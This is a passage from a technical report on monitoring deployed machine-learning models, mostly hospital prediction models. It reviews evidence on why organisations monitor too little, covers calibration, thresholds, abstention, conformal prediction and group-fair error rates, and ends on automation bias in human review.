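### Many tools, little evidence that they work

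Organisations can choose from many monitoring methods and products, but few have good evidence behind them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic publications and 57 were preprints, company websites and similar material. It included only methods that practitioners had developed or used.

Of the 94 sources, 78 presented a method or tool:

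- 45 gave no formal evaluation. Most of these were websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.
- 24 described tests on stored data or in controlled conditions.
- Nine described an evaluation in a live system.

Company websites often give customer numbers. Coralogix, for example, says that more than 4,000 teams use its product. This is evidence of sales, but a buyer needs to know how many faults the product catches and how many false alarms it raises.

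When researchers evaluated methods, they mostly measured whether a method detected a change and how much computing it needed. They seldom measured whether staff made better decisions or whether the people affected were better off. Only two of the 94 sources described monitoring for a change in P(y | x), a distribution shift that can occur even when the inputs look ordinary.

Coverage was also incomplete. The review divides a deployed system into five layers: preparing the data, running the model, coordinating the steps of an AI agent, the computers and networks, and the application in which people use the output. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. Four layers would completely cover a model that predicts sepsis, which has no agent layer, but most sources covered three or fewer. These gaps matter because a fault can begin in one layer and become visible in another.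 If a laboratory changes its units, for example, engineers who watch only the risk scores will see them shift without learning why.

### What kind of evidence do the explanations have?

People who work on machine learning give many reasons for missing checks. Most of the evidence comes from their own accounts, which can identify a real difficulty without showing that it stops anyone from monitoring. The hospital survey is more useful for comparing organisations, because it is large enough to show which ones monitor less.

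| Type of hospital, 2024 | Monitored most or all models |
|---|---|
| Independent | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Government-owned | 48% |
| Non-profit | 56% |
| For-profit | 81% |
| Uses the leading health record supplier | 63% |
| Uses another supplier | 49% |

These differences are measured, although still from self-reports, and the hospital characteristics overlap. For instance, independent hospitals are also more likely to be small and rural, so the table cannot separate the effect of one characteristic from the effects of the others.

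The widest collection of expert opinion comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and their main concern was generative AI. The report groups the participants' comments by subject but does not measure how often each barrier prevents monitoring.

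Naveed and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the 94 sources in their review reported each difficulty and how many offered at least a partial remedy.

| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources offering a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibility and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between competing aims, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Setting thresholds and avoiding poor alerts | 15 | 19 |
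| Missing or late ground truth | 15 | 8 |
| Privacy and control of data | 10 | 6 |
| Lack of standards | 9 | 2 |
| Cost and computing | 8 | 14 |

The second column shows that technical problems have attracted far more attempted solutions than organisational ones. The counts do not measure how serious each difficulty is, because many of the mentions came from tool websites, and companies have a commercial reason to describe the problems their products address.

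### Research rewards and missing outcomes

Academic researchers advance their careers mainly by publishing, and a high score on a public dataset is easier to publish than two years of monitoring. This would explain why 31 of the 34 sepsis studies in the review described earlier used old records, and why so few monitoring methods have live evaluations. But none of the surveys or reviews tested whether these incentives are the cause. Another possible cause is that a live evaluation requires a partner organisation and permission to use its data. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that approval can take months even for studies exempt from the usual review of research on people.

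Research rewards also cannot explain why organisations neglect simple methods that require no new research, such as plotting the median of each input, as the San Diego team does. In their 2025 survey, Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners still struggled with distribution shift despite the many published methods for detecting it. The researchers could not tell whether practitioners were unaware of the methods, found them too immature or thought them too expensive.

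Missing ground truth is a more direct obstacle. Rao and colleagues list it as a barrier, and 15 of the 94 sources in the 2026 review mention it. But only 8% of the difficulties described by people who already monitored, in the 2025 survey, concerned data quality or missing outcomes. That figure rests on very few comments, since about 31 people answered the question, and it excludes people who gave up on monitoring for lack of outcomes.

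The hospital survey provides a better test. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy on local data, while 58% monitored most or all of them after implementation, so at least 13% did the first but not the second. These hospitals had obtained outcomes for most of their models at least once, so a complete lack of ground truth cannot explain why they stopped there. They may not have had enough staff time to keep collecting outcomes.

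Late outcomes probably affect what people monitor more than whether they monitor. In the survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues, 63% of respondents said their projects monitored inputs and outputs, which does not require outcomes. Only 13% said their projects monitored fairness, which usually requires outcomes and information about each person's group. Statistical methods can make some use of late or incomplete outcomes, as the section on slow losses of accuracy explains.

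### Thresholds, false alarms and what to do about a real one

People who already monitor find it hard to set the thresholds for alerts. In the 2025 survey, setting up and configuring monitors accounted for 31% of the difficulties respondents described, and extra work and cost, including false alarms, accounted for 40%. Respondents most often chose automatic setup of monitors when asked about improvements.

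A simple calculation shows how quickly false alarms accumulate. Suppose a hospital has 20 models and checks 10 measurements on each of them every week. That makes 200 checks. If each check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the hospital should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a week

Cutting the chance of a false alarm to 1% reduces the number from ten a week to two, but real changes then have to be larger or last longer to trigger an alarm. If each false alarm takes two hours to investigate, investigating ten a week takes 20 hours, half of one person's job. People who receive that many may also stop investigating them. Engineers call this alert fatigue, and it affects nurses too, as the ignored warning scores at Duke showed.

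In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked on machine learning for safety-critical systems in vehicles, telecommunications and similar fields. Five said they had trouble defining what a runtime monitor should measure and where to set its limits. One was unsure how a model's confidence score relates to what can go wrong. Another had found that passing the model's outputs through a second check made the system miss more of what it was supposed to detect.

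These accounts show that thresholds make monitoring harder, but not that thresholds lead organisations to abandon it, because no study followed an organisation through that decision. In the survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues, only about 30% of respondents rated monitoring as difficult, compared with almost 50% for deployment. The researchers suggest that people may have rated monitoring as easy because they had little experience of it.

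The work of diagnosing a fault after an alarm may discourage people more. Finding the root cause of a problem was the most widely reported difficulty in the review by Naveed and colleagues, with 31 mentions. Software can raise an alarm automatically, but somebody usually has to search through logs and data by hand to find the fault. In the 2025 survey, about 40% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took at least three days. Managers have less reason to pay for monitoring if they doubt that their team can diagnose the faults it detects.

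### Suppliers and users

A hospital that buys a model may assume that the supplier is monitoring it, while the supplier assumes that the hospital is. Each also has only part of the information needed for monitoring. The supplier knows how the model works and what data it was trained on, but usually cannot see data on the hospital's patients or their outcomes. The hospital has the outcomes but may not know how the model works or when the supplier last changed it.

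Rao and colleagues found, in both the workshops and the papers, that developers often do not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. Privacy promises to business customers may also stop a company from sharing what it does know. Some users, in turn, know too little about the models they use. One automotive engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the team could see only a model's inputs and outputs, because the supplier would not disclose the details. If the system behaved wrongly, the team could not tell whether the car had misidentified an object, planned badly or carried out a good plan incorrectly.

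Responsibility can also become unclear within one organisation. In the 2024 hospital survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four groups. The survey had no question about who would switch a model off. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each may also leave the work to the others.

There is fairly good evidence that information is missing, but only weak evidence that outside supply causes less monitoring. For-profit hospitals reported the most monitoring, at 81%, even though 79% of those that use predictive models get some from companies other than their health record supplier. Customers of the leading health record supplier also reported more monitoring than customers of other suppliers. This may be because a supplier provides monitoring tools with its models, or because a large hospital chain has staff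 who can demand information. Either explanation would suggest that how the supplier and user divide the work matters more than whether the hospital bought its model.

### Staff, money and speed

Cost is the best-supported explanation because it fits both people's complaints and the measured differences. Among hospitals in a multi-hospital system, 62% monitored most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. This 24-percentage-point gap is twice the gap between the largest and smallest hospitals. One possible reason is that a health system can share one monitoring team among many hospitals, while an independent 300-bed hospital must hire its own. Another is that one office may have answered the survey for several hospitals in the same system, so that its answer was counted several times.

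Monitoring takes specialist work as well as software. Someone has to choose measurements, collect outcomes, investigate alarms and repeat this work when the model changes. Participants in the NIST workshops reported trouble hiring people with the skills to do it, and warned that an organisation without such specialists may be overconfident about its models. In the survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues, many respondents said they had to build their own monitoring tools and had no experience of doing so.

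Computing is a smaller cost for most hospital models, which produce a few numbers per patient. Computing power is more of a constraint in a car, where the monitor shares a small computer with software that must respond in time. It also matters for generative AI, because a common way to check a long answer is to run it through another large model. The surveys record complaints about cost but not amounts, so they cannot show whether organisations cannot afford monitoring or prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

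Participants in the NIST workshops also blamed competition. They described a culture of releasing products quickly even where mistakes have serious consequences, and one said that companies have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. This explanation is plausible for companies that develop AI, but it is the participants' opinion, and no survey compared companies under different levels of competitive pressure.

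For-profit hospitals reported the most monitoring, although one might expect them to skip checks. They were also slow to adopt generative AI. In 2024, only 6.5% of them used it in their health records, compared with 41% of non-profit hospitals.

Some evidence suggests that the hospitals quickest to adopt generative AI are not the most careful. Everson and colleagues looked at whether hospitals checked their predictive models for accuracy, checked them for bias, and monitored them after implementation. Of the hospitals that did all three for most or all of their models, 40% already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one. But the pattern is not consistent, because 28% of hospitals that did none used it. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, the researchers still found that thorough evaluators were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within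 a year than to be using it already. Careful evaluation may take time, or cautious hospitals may both evaluate and adopt more slowly.

### Standards and privacy

Engineers often say they do not know what adequate monitoring would look like. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said the safety standards at their companies gave unsuitable guidance for developing machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware, but for software it prescribes a development process instead. Rao and colleagues heard repeated requests for guidance on what to measure, how to report incidents and what to do when a monitor finds something unusual.

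A lack of standards could reduce monitoring at all hospitals, but it cannot explain why some monitor much more than others, because they all had access to the same guidance. It could also make monitoring less useful, since hospitals that measure the same model differently cannot easily compare results. Legal duties to monitor differ between industries and countries (see the section on regulators).

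Good monitoring often requires detailed records of what people asked and what the system did, which conflicts with privacy. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, since the time and details of an event can identify the person. Publishing only totals protects people better but hides the individual cases that would explain a fault.

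Privacy is a poor reason for a hospital not to monitor its own sepsis model, because the hospital already holds its patients' records and can calculate the model's accuracy without sending them anywhere. Privacy is a much better reason for a supplier not to collect data from hundreds of hospitals, or for a company not to read private conversations with its chatbot.

### When is light monitoring reasonable?

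Some of the missing monitoring may be a sensible choice. A model that predicts which patients will miss appointments can be wrong for weeks and waste only some telephone calls, and the staff who make the calls may notice the fault themselves. A rough estimate of what monitoring is worth each year is

benefit = f × (T₀ − T₁) × h

where f is the number of serious faults a year, T₀ is how many days a fault lasts without monitoring, T₁ is how many days it lasts with monitoring, and h is the harm it does each day.

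Suppose a model has one serious fault every two years, and monitoring shortens each fault from 60 days to 10. If the model predicts missed appointments and a fault wastes $40 a day, monitoring saves 0.5 × 50 × 40 = $1,000 a year, which is probably less than the cost of half a day of an analyst's time each month. If the model predicts sepsis and a fault leads to one avoidable death every 50 days, the same monitoring prevents one death every two years. Few hospitals would object to spending half a day a month on that.

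Staff have limited attention, which strengthens the case for treating models differently. Naveed and colleagues observe in their 2026 review that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more manual investigation without improving the response. For example, an analyst investigating a false alarm from the appointment model has less time to check the sepsis model.

The argument holds only if the harm is small, reversible and easy for someone to notice, and people can misjudge all three. For example, a clinic might start to double-book patients whom the model expects to miss their appointments. A fault could then leave the same patients waiting every time, which is worse than a wasted telephone call. Harm that is small for each person can also be large in total. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that reports of individual incidents may miss harm spread over thousands of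 people, none of whom can see it in their own case.

Even light monitoring has to include some safeguards. For a low-stakes model, these could be automatic checks for missing or impossible inputs, a yearly accuracy check, and a named person who can switch the model off. The yearly check should also establish whether anyone has started using the model for a more serious purpose.

This possibility affects how we should read the survey figures. Huang and colleagues found that hospitals' clinical uses of predictive models stayed stable between 2023 and 2024, while the share of hospitals using them for billing rose by 19.9 percentage points and for scheduling by 14.3. A hospital that watches its sepsis model closely and checks its scheduling model once a year could truthfully say that it monitors only "some" of its models. So could a hospital that monitors only its scheduling model. The surveys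 count both the same way, although the second hospital is taking a much greater risk with its patients.

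## How can a model's outputs be corrected before anyone acts on them?

Post-processing leaves the model unchanged, so a hospital can use it on a model it bought and cannot retrain. Most methods learn their correction from past cases with known outcomes and can fail when new cases stop resembling the old ones.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, engineers sort a model's predictions into bins of similar probability. In each bin they compare the average stated probability with how often the prediction came true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarise the gaps as the **expected calibration error** (ECE):

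ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 800 patients an average risk of 10% and 200 patients an average risk of 60%. If 8% of the 800 and 40% of the 200 develop the condition, the gaps are 2 and 20 percentage points, and

ECE = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percentage points

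The average does not show the 20-point error for the patients doctors are most likely to treat. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would have no calibration error, but its predictions would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

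### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Most classifiers first calculate a raw score for each possible answer and then convert the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the probability of the first is

p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the raw scores. Scores of 4 and 0 give 54.6 / 55.6, or 98%.

**Temperature scaling** divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before the scores are converted to probabilities. For example, raw scores of 4 and 0 give the first answer a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. This corrects the model if it is right only 88% of the time when it states 98%. Engineers choose the T that makes the known outcomes of held-out cases most probable. Scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

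**Platt scaling** is an older method for yes-or-no predictions. It turns a single raw score z into a probability with two adjustable numbers:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

Multiplying by a stretches or compresses the scores, and adding b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling has no equivalent of b, so it cannot make the shift needed when a condition is more or less common than it was in the training data.

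UC Davis Health in California has a model of this kind that helps staff find patients who may need support to stay out of hospital. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay. These events are much rarer among patients overall, so the model's probabilities were far too high. If 6% of patients have such an event, the right shift is b = ln(0.06 / 0.94) = −2.75, and a predicted risk of 60% becomes about 9%.

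Simple corrections often work best. In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut one image classifier's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A variant with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the error to 25.5%, because it fitted random noise in the calibration cases. Platt scaling can also fail if its curve has the wrong shape. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease models, Platt scaling raised one model's calibration error from 3% to 31%, probably because that model's scores did not rise steadily with risk. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down, reduced the same model's error to 1.5%.

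### Recalibrating for a new place or a later date

Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration cases and future cases come from the same distribution. The kidney study tested what happens when they don't. Its five models all had an ECE below 0.03 on data from their original source. On a small public sample of records from another hospital, their ECE was 0.67 to 0.75 higher, so the stated probabilities were wrong by about 70 percentage points on average. The researchers intended this as a stress test, and few hospitals would see such an extreme mismatch.

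In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied a readmission model in live use at one large urban hospital and two smaller, mostly rural ones in Tennessee. A correction fitted at the urban hospital worked less well at the other two. Fitting a correction at each smaller hospital moved calibration closer to the ideal but made it more erratic, because these hospitals had too few patients.

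| Hospital | Cases needed to recalibrate | Cases available in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| Rural, larger | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Rural, smaller | 15,299 | 905 |

At its 2024 volume, the smallest hospital would need almost ten years to collect enough cases, and its patients and treatments would change in the meantime. Pooling the data did not help much because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the cases. Duplicating existing cases to reach the required number worked at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one, probably because copies add no new information.

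Recent data can correct a model whose calibration has worsened over time. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), recalibration cut the error of credit models on later loans by 64% to 93%. But the correction used outcomes from the same later period, which a lender would not yet have had. A live system has to correct today's predictions with older outcomes, and this can make them worse. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on advertisements. In one run, the models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many on Wednesday, so a correction fitted on Monday would have made Wednesday's predictions worse. Across the tests, recalibration usually helped when a model was clearly miscalibrated and sometimes did harm when it was not. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment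 Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) found that recalibrating on a fixed schedule lowered the average error but made the error vary more from one period to the next.

It therefore seems better to recalibrate when measurements show a need than on a fixed schedule. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting Platt scaling to 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions, checking calibration every quarter, and refitting only if calibration moves outside preset limits. This is sensible for a large hospital, but judging by the Tennessee figures, 6 to 12 months would probably be too short for a small one.

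### Choosing a threshold from costs

An organisation can use calibrated probabilities to work out when to act. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the theory for errors of unequal cost. Let p be the probability that a patient has the condition, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing.

- Acting is a mistake if the patient does not have the condition, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
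- Not acting is a mistake if the patient does have it, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the risk threshold for treatment is 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. For 1,000 patients who each have a 10% risk, treating them all produces 900 false alarms, or 900 units of harm, while treating none of them misses 100 cases, or 1,900 units. At a 3% risk, the totals are 970 and 570, so it is better to wait.

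The harm from each kind of error is often hard to state, and people disagree about it. Working backwards from a proposed threshold can help. A team that wants to act at a probability of 20% implicitly assumes that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, and doctors may reject that assumption once they see it. The harm can also differ between cases. In a fraud detection example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the cost of an error depends on the transaction amount, so a bank should investigate a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one.

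The rule also leaves out staff time. Duke set its sepsis threshold partly by how many alerts one nurse could handle, and UC Davis set its cutoff by the capacity of its outreach staff. When staff capacity is the limit, the organisation should compare the cases that a small change in the threshold would add or drop, and ask whether more staff would be worth the money.

A good threshold can become wrong when prevalence changes. Suppose a condition falls from 10% of patients to 5%, while patients who have it look the same as before. A patient to whom the model still gives a 5% risk now has a true risk of about 2.4%. At the costs above, treating that patient costs about twice as much on average as waiting. The alerts would look normal, and only outcome data or a separate estimate of prevalence would reveal the problem.

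### Abstention

A threshold forces a decision on every case, but a system can also abstain on the doubtful ones. The standard method is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 in work on pattern recognition. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost d. If the model's most probable answer has probability p_max, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p_max. The system should therefore answer when

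p_max ≥ 1 − d

If a referral is a twentieth as bad as an error, d is 0.05 and the system answers only when it estimates at least a 95% probability that its answer is correct.

The same reasoning works when misses and false alarms carry different losses. If the loss is still 19 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and is 0.4 for a referral, the lowest expected loss comes from doing nothing below a risk of about 2%, acting above 60%, and referring everyone in between.

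When a system abstains on some cases, it lowers its coverage, the share of cases it answers, in return for a lower error rate on the cases it does answer. In this invented example, a model has handled 1,000 cases at three levels of confidence.

| Cases the system answers | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 76 | 7.6% |
| The 900 with confidence of 90% or more | 90% | 36 | 4.0% |
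| The 600 with confidence of 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

The result in the last row depends on referring 400 cases to someone else, including 70 of the 76 that the model would have got wrong. If these cases are also difficult for people, the error rate of the whole service may fall much less than the table suggests. A fair evaluation also includes the errors and delays in the referred cases.

Chow's rule depends on the model's confidence being calibrated, but after a distribution shift a model can give wrong answers with high confidence. Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, trained models to detect attacks in network traffic from 2017 and tested them on traffic from a year later, and also did the reverse. The data came from researchers' test networks, and the attack tools had really changed between the two years. One model detected no attacks, yet a standard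 method that estimates accuracy from confidence put its accuracy at 100%. A rule based on confidence would have accepted its answers. The San Diego sepsis system's check for unfamiliar records reduces this risk because it applies regardless of the model's score.

### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows.

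1. Collect 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose own score is at most q, which means every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

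Suppose q is 0.85. For a breathless patient, the model gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30%, a blood clot in the lung 10% and other causes 5%. The set contains pneumonia and heart failure, because only these reach 1 − q, or 15%.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 positions, and whenever it does, the set contains the right answer. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, is 90% even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, but a poor model's sets will be too large to be useful.

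The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, which users can easily misread. A hospital that calibrates on 99 cases may get long-run coverage anywhere from about 84% to 95%, depending on which cases it happens to draw. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to roughly 88% to 92%.

Coverage is also an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the correct answer for group A and never do for group B, coverage is exactly 90%. A doctor who relied on that figure when seeing a member of group B would be badly misled.

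Nobody can fully remove this weakness without further assumptions. A guarantee for every individual would have to hold even if patients with one exact combination of age, symptoms and history behaved unlike everybody else, and the data may contain no such patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, for numerical predictions, only infinitely wide ranges could meet that requirement. They also prove that a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, requires ranges about as wide as those with 99.5% coverage overall.

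A hospital can do better for groups it names in advance by running the procedure separately for each. Each group then needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for a 90% target. With eight or fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so every answer goes into the set.

The argument about ranks fails under distribution shift, because the new case is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Recent tests on public research data show how much coverage can fall.

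- Ahmed and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage in each class of network traffic. In the worst case, they got 1.6% on traffic from the other year.
- *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to pancreatic tumours from a different group of patients. With a target of 95%, the best method reached about 85%, and a correction for differences in the inputs did not close the gap.
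- *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested eye scans from another site. One model's coverage was 75%. Recalibrating with labels for 10% of the new site's scans restored it to 95%, but the share of sets with a single answer fell from 95% to 21%.

In the eye-scan test, the recalibrated method's lower certainty was justified, but a clinic that planned to act on single answers and refer the rest would have had to refer about four scans in five. Large sets can also contain implausible answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with several experts' labels for the same cell images, and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

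Growing prediction sets can be a useful warning. In all 12 of Ahmed and colleagues' trials, the conformal method's abstention rate correctly signalled the shift, even though coverage had collapsed.

### Rules that limit outputs

Engineers can catch some errors without statistics by writing fixed rules that a model's output must satisfy, such as a maximum drug dose, a maximum change from the last dose, or a ban on medicines the patient is allergic to. Other examples are the San Diego system's pause on repeat alerts and content filters for generated text. Rules need no calibration data, and engineers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test the model.

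A rule can cut a forbidden output back to the limit or reject it entirely. Cutting back suits small violations. For large ones, rejecting the output and switching to a fallback is safer, because an output far outside the limit is evidence that something is wrong with the model or its inputs. For example, if a faulty model recommends 60 units of insulin for a patient who needs none, and the limit is 10, cutting the dose to 10 units would make the output look reasonable but might still harm the patient. Whichever correction it applies, the software should record it, because unrecorded corrections may hide a growing fault.

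A rule is reliable only if its authors knew the safe limits and its input data are correct. An allergy rule is useless if nobody has recorded the allergy. A rule can also become wrong in a new setting, such as when a hospital applies a limit written for adults on a children's ward. Rules also don't correct wrong outputs inside the permitted range, where most of a reasonably good model's errors will be.

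### Equalising error rates between groups

One threshold for everyone can produce different error rates in different groups. Gupta and colleagues measured this at UC Davis Health, where staff used a cutoff score of 60 for all patients. The figures below are for unplanned hospital stays.

| Group | Hospitalised within a year | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.9% | 51.1% | 33.5% |
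| Hispanic | 4.9% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| White | 4.4% | 39.2% | 20.1% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 30.0% | 20.5% |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a way to remove differences in error rates between groups after training. Their main criterion, **equalised odds**, requires the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every group. A weaker criterion, **equal opportunity**, requires only the same sensitivity. To apply equalised odds, engineers plot the sensitivity and specificity that each threshold gives for each group, and look for a combination that is achievable in every group. Each group then gets its own threshold. If no single threshold gives the right combination for a group, the software chooses at random between two.

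The method needs no retraining, and Hardt and colleagues argue that it gives organisations an incentive to collect better data on any group for which a model predicts poorly, because they have to accept worse performance for everyone until they do. But there are serious objections.

If a model has the same error rates in groups with different outcome rates, an alert indicates a different level of risk in each group. Suppose the UC Davis model had 50% sensitivity and 92% specificity in every group. By the formula for positive predictive value, 38% of flagged Black patients would later have an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 19% of flagged Asian American or Pacific Islander patients. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that no risk score can be calibrated in each group and also balance its errors between them unless the groups have the same outcome rate or the model predicts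 perfectly.

The method can also treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group, or even by chance. If a miss does the same harm in both groups, and so does a false alarm, the cost rule gives one threshold for everyone. Departing from that threshold causes avoidable harm and may be unlawful in some settings.

At UC Davis, calibrating the model by group and equalising its sensitivity across groups would have opposite effects on Black patients. Among patients with the same score, Black patients went to hospital more often than white patients, so calibrating by group would raise their risk estimates relative to those of white patients, and more of them would receive help at any given level of risk. But the model's sensitivity was already highest for Black patients among the four groups in the table, so equalising it would direct more of the help to other groups. For a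 programme that offers help according to need, calibration by group seems the better first step.

Both corrections depend on the quality of the outcome data. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial model that used past spending on care as a measure of illness. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other equally ill patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Equalising error rates against the spending data would not have fixed this flaw. When the researchers ran a simulation using a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

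Group thresholds also have practical limits. UC Davis had no recorded race or ethnicity for 9.7% of patients. Only 25 of its American Indian or Alaska Native patients had an unplanned hospital stay, so the sensitivity for that group could have been anywhere from 28% to 69%. With so few cases, a threshold for the group would depend mostly on chance, and a change in who uses the hospital would soon make it outdated.

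### How often do reviewers accept wrong outputs?

Many organisations rely on a person to catch whatever the other corrections miss. Review of this kind is itself a correction with an error rate. If a model is wrong in a share e of cases, reviewers catch a share r of its errors, and they wrongly change a share w of its correct outputs, the error rate after review is

e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases. If reviewers correct 40% of the errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs, the error rate falls only to 4.9%.

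People tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call **automation bias**. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these grades were correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

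| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not show how often wrong advice gets through in a real clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Every reading came with a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

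Newer studies compare readings with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) gave nine readers brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Expertise may protect people better than it appeared to in the mammography figures, although each group made only 30 readings.

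A missing warning can also mislead people. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers looked at those cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Raising the warning threshold spares readers some false alarms, but they may then find it harder to spot the cancers that the system no longer marks.

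*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of the opposite mistake, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The nurses at Duke who ignored most of their early warning alerts had a more practical reason, since so many of the alerts were useless, but in both situations correct outputs go unused.

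Despite these results, people may still do better with AI overall. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The experiments on wrong advice deliberately include many errors, while the trial measured the net effect at a real system's error rate. A distribution shift could raise that rate, and reviewers who had learned to trust the system before the shift might be slow to notice.

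### What makes review effective

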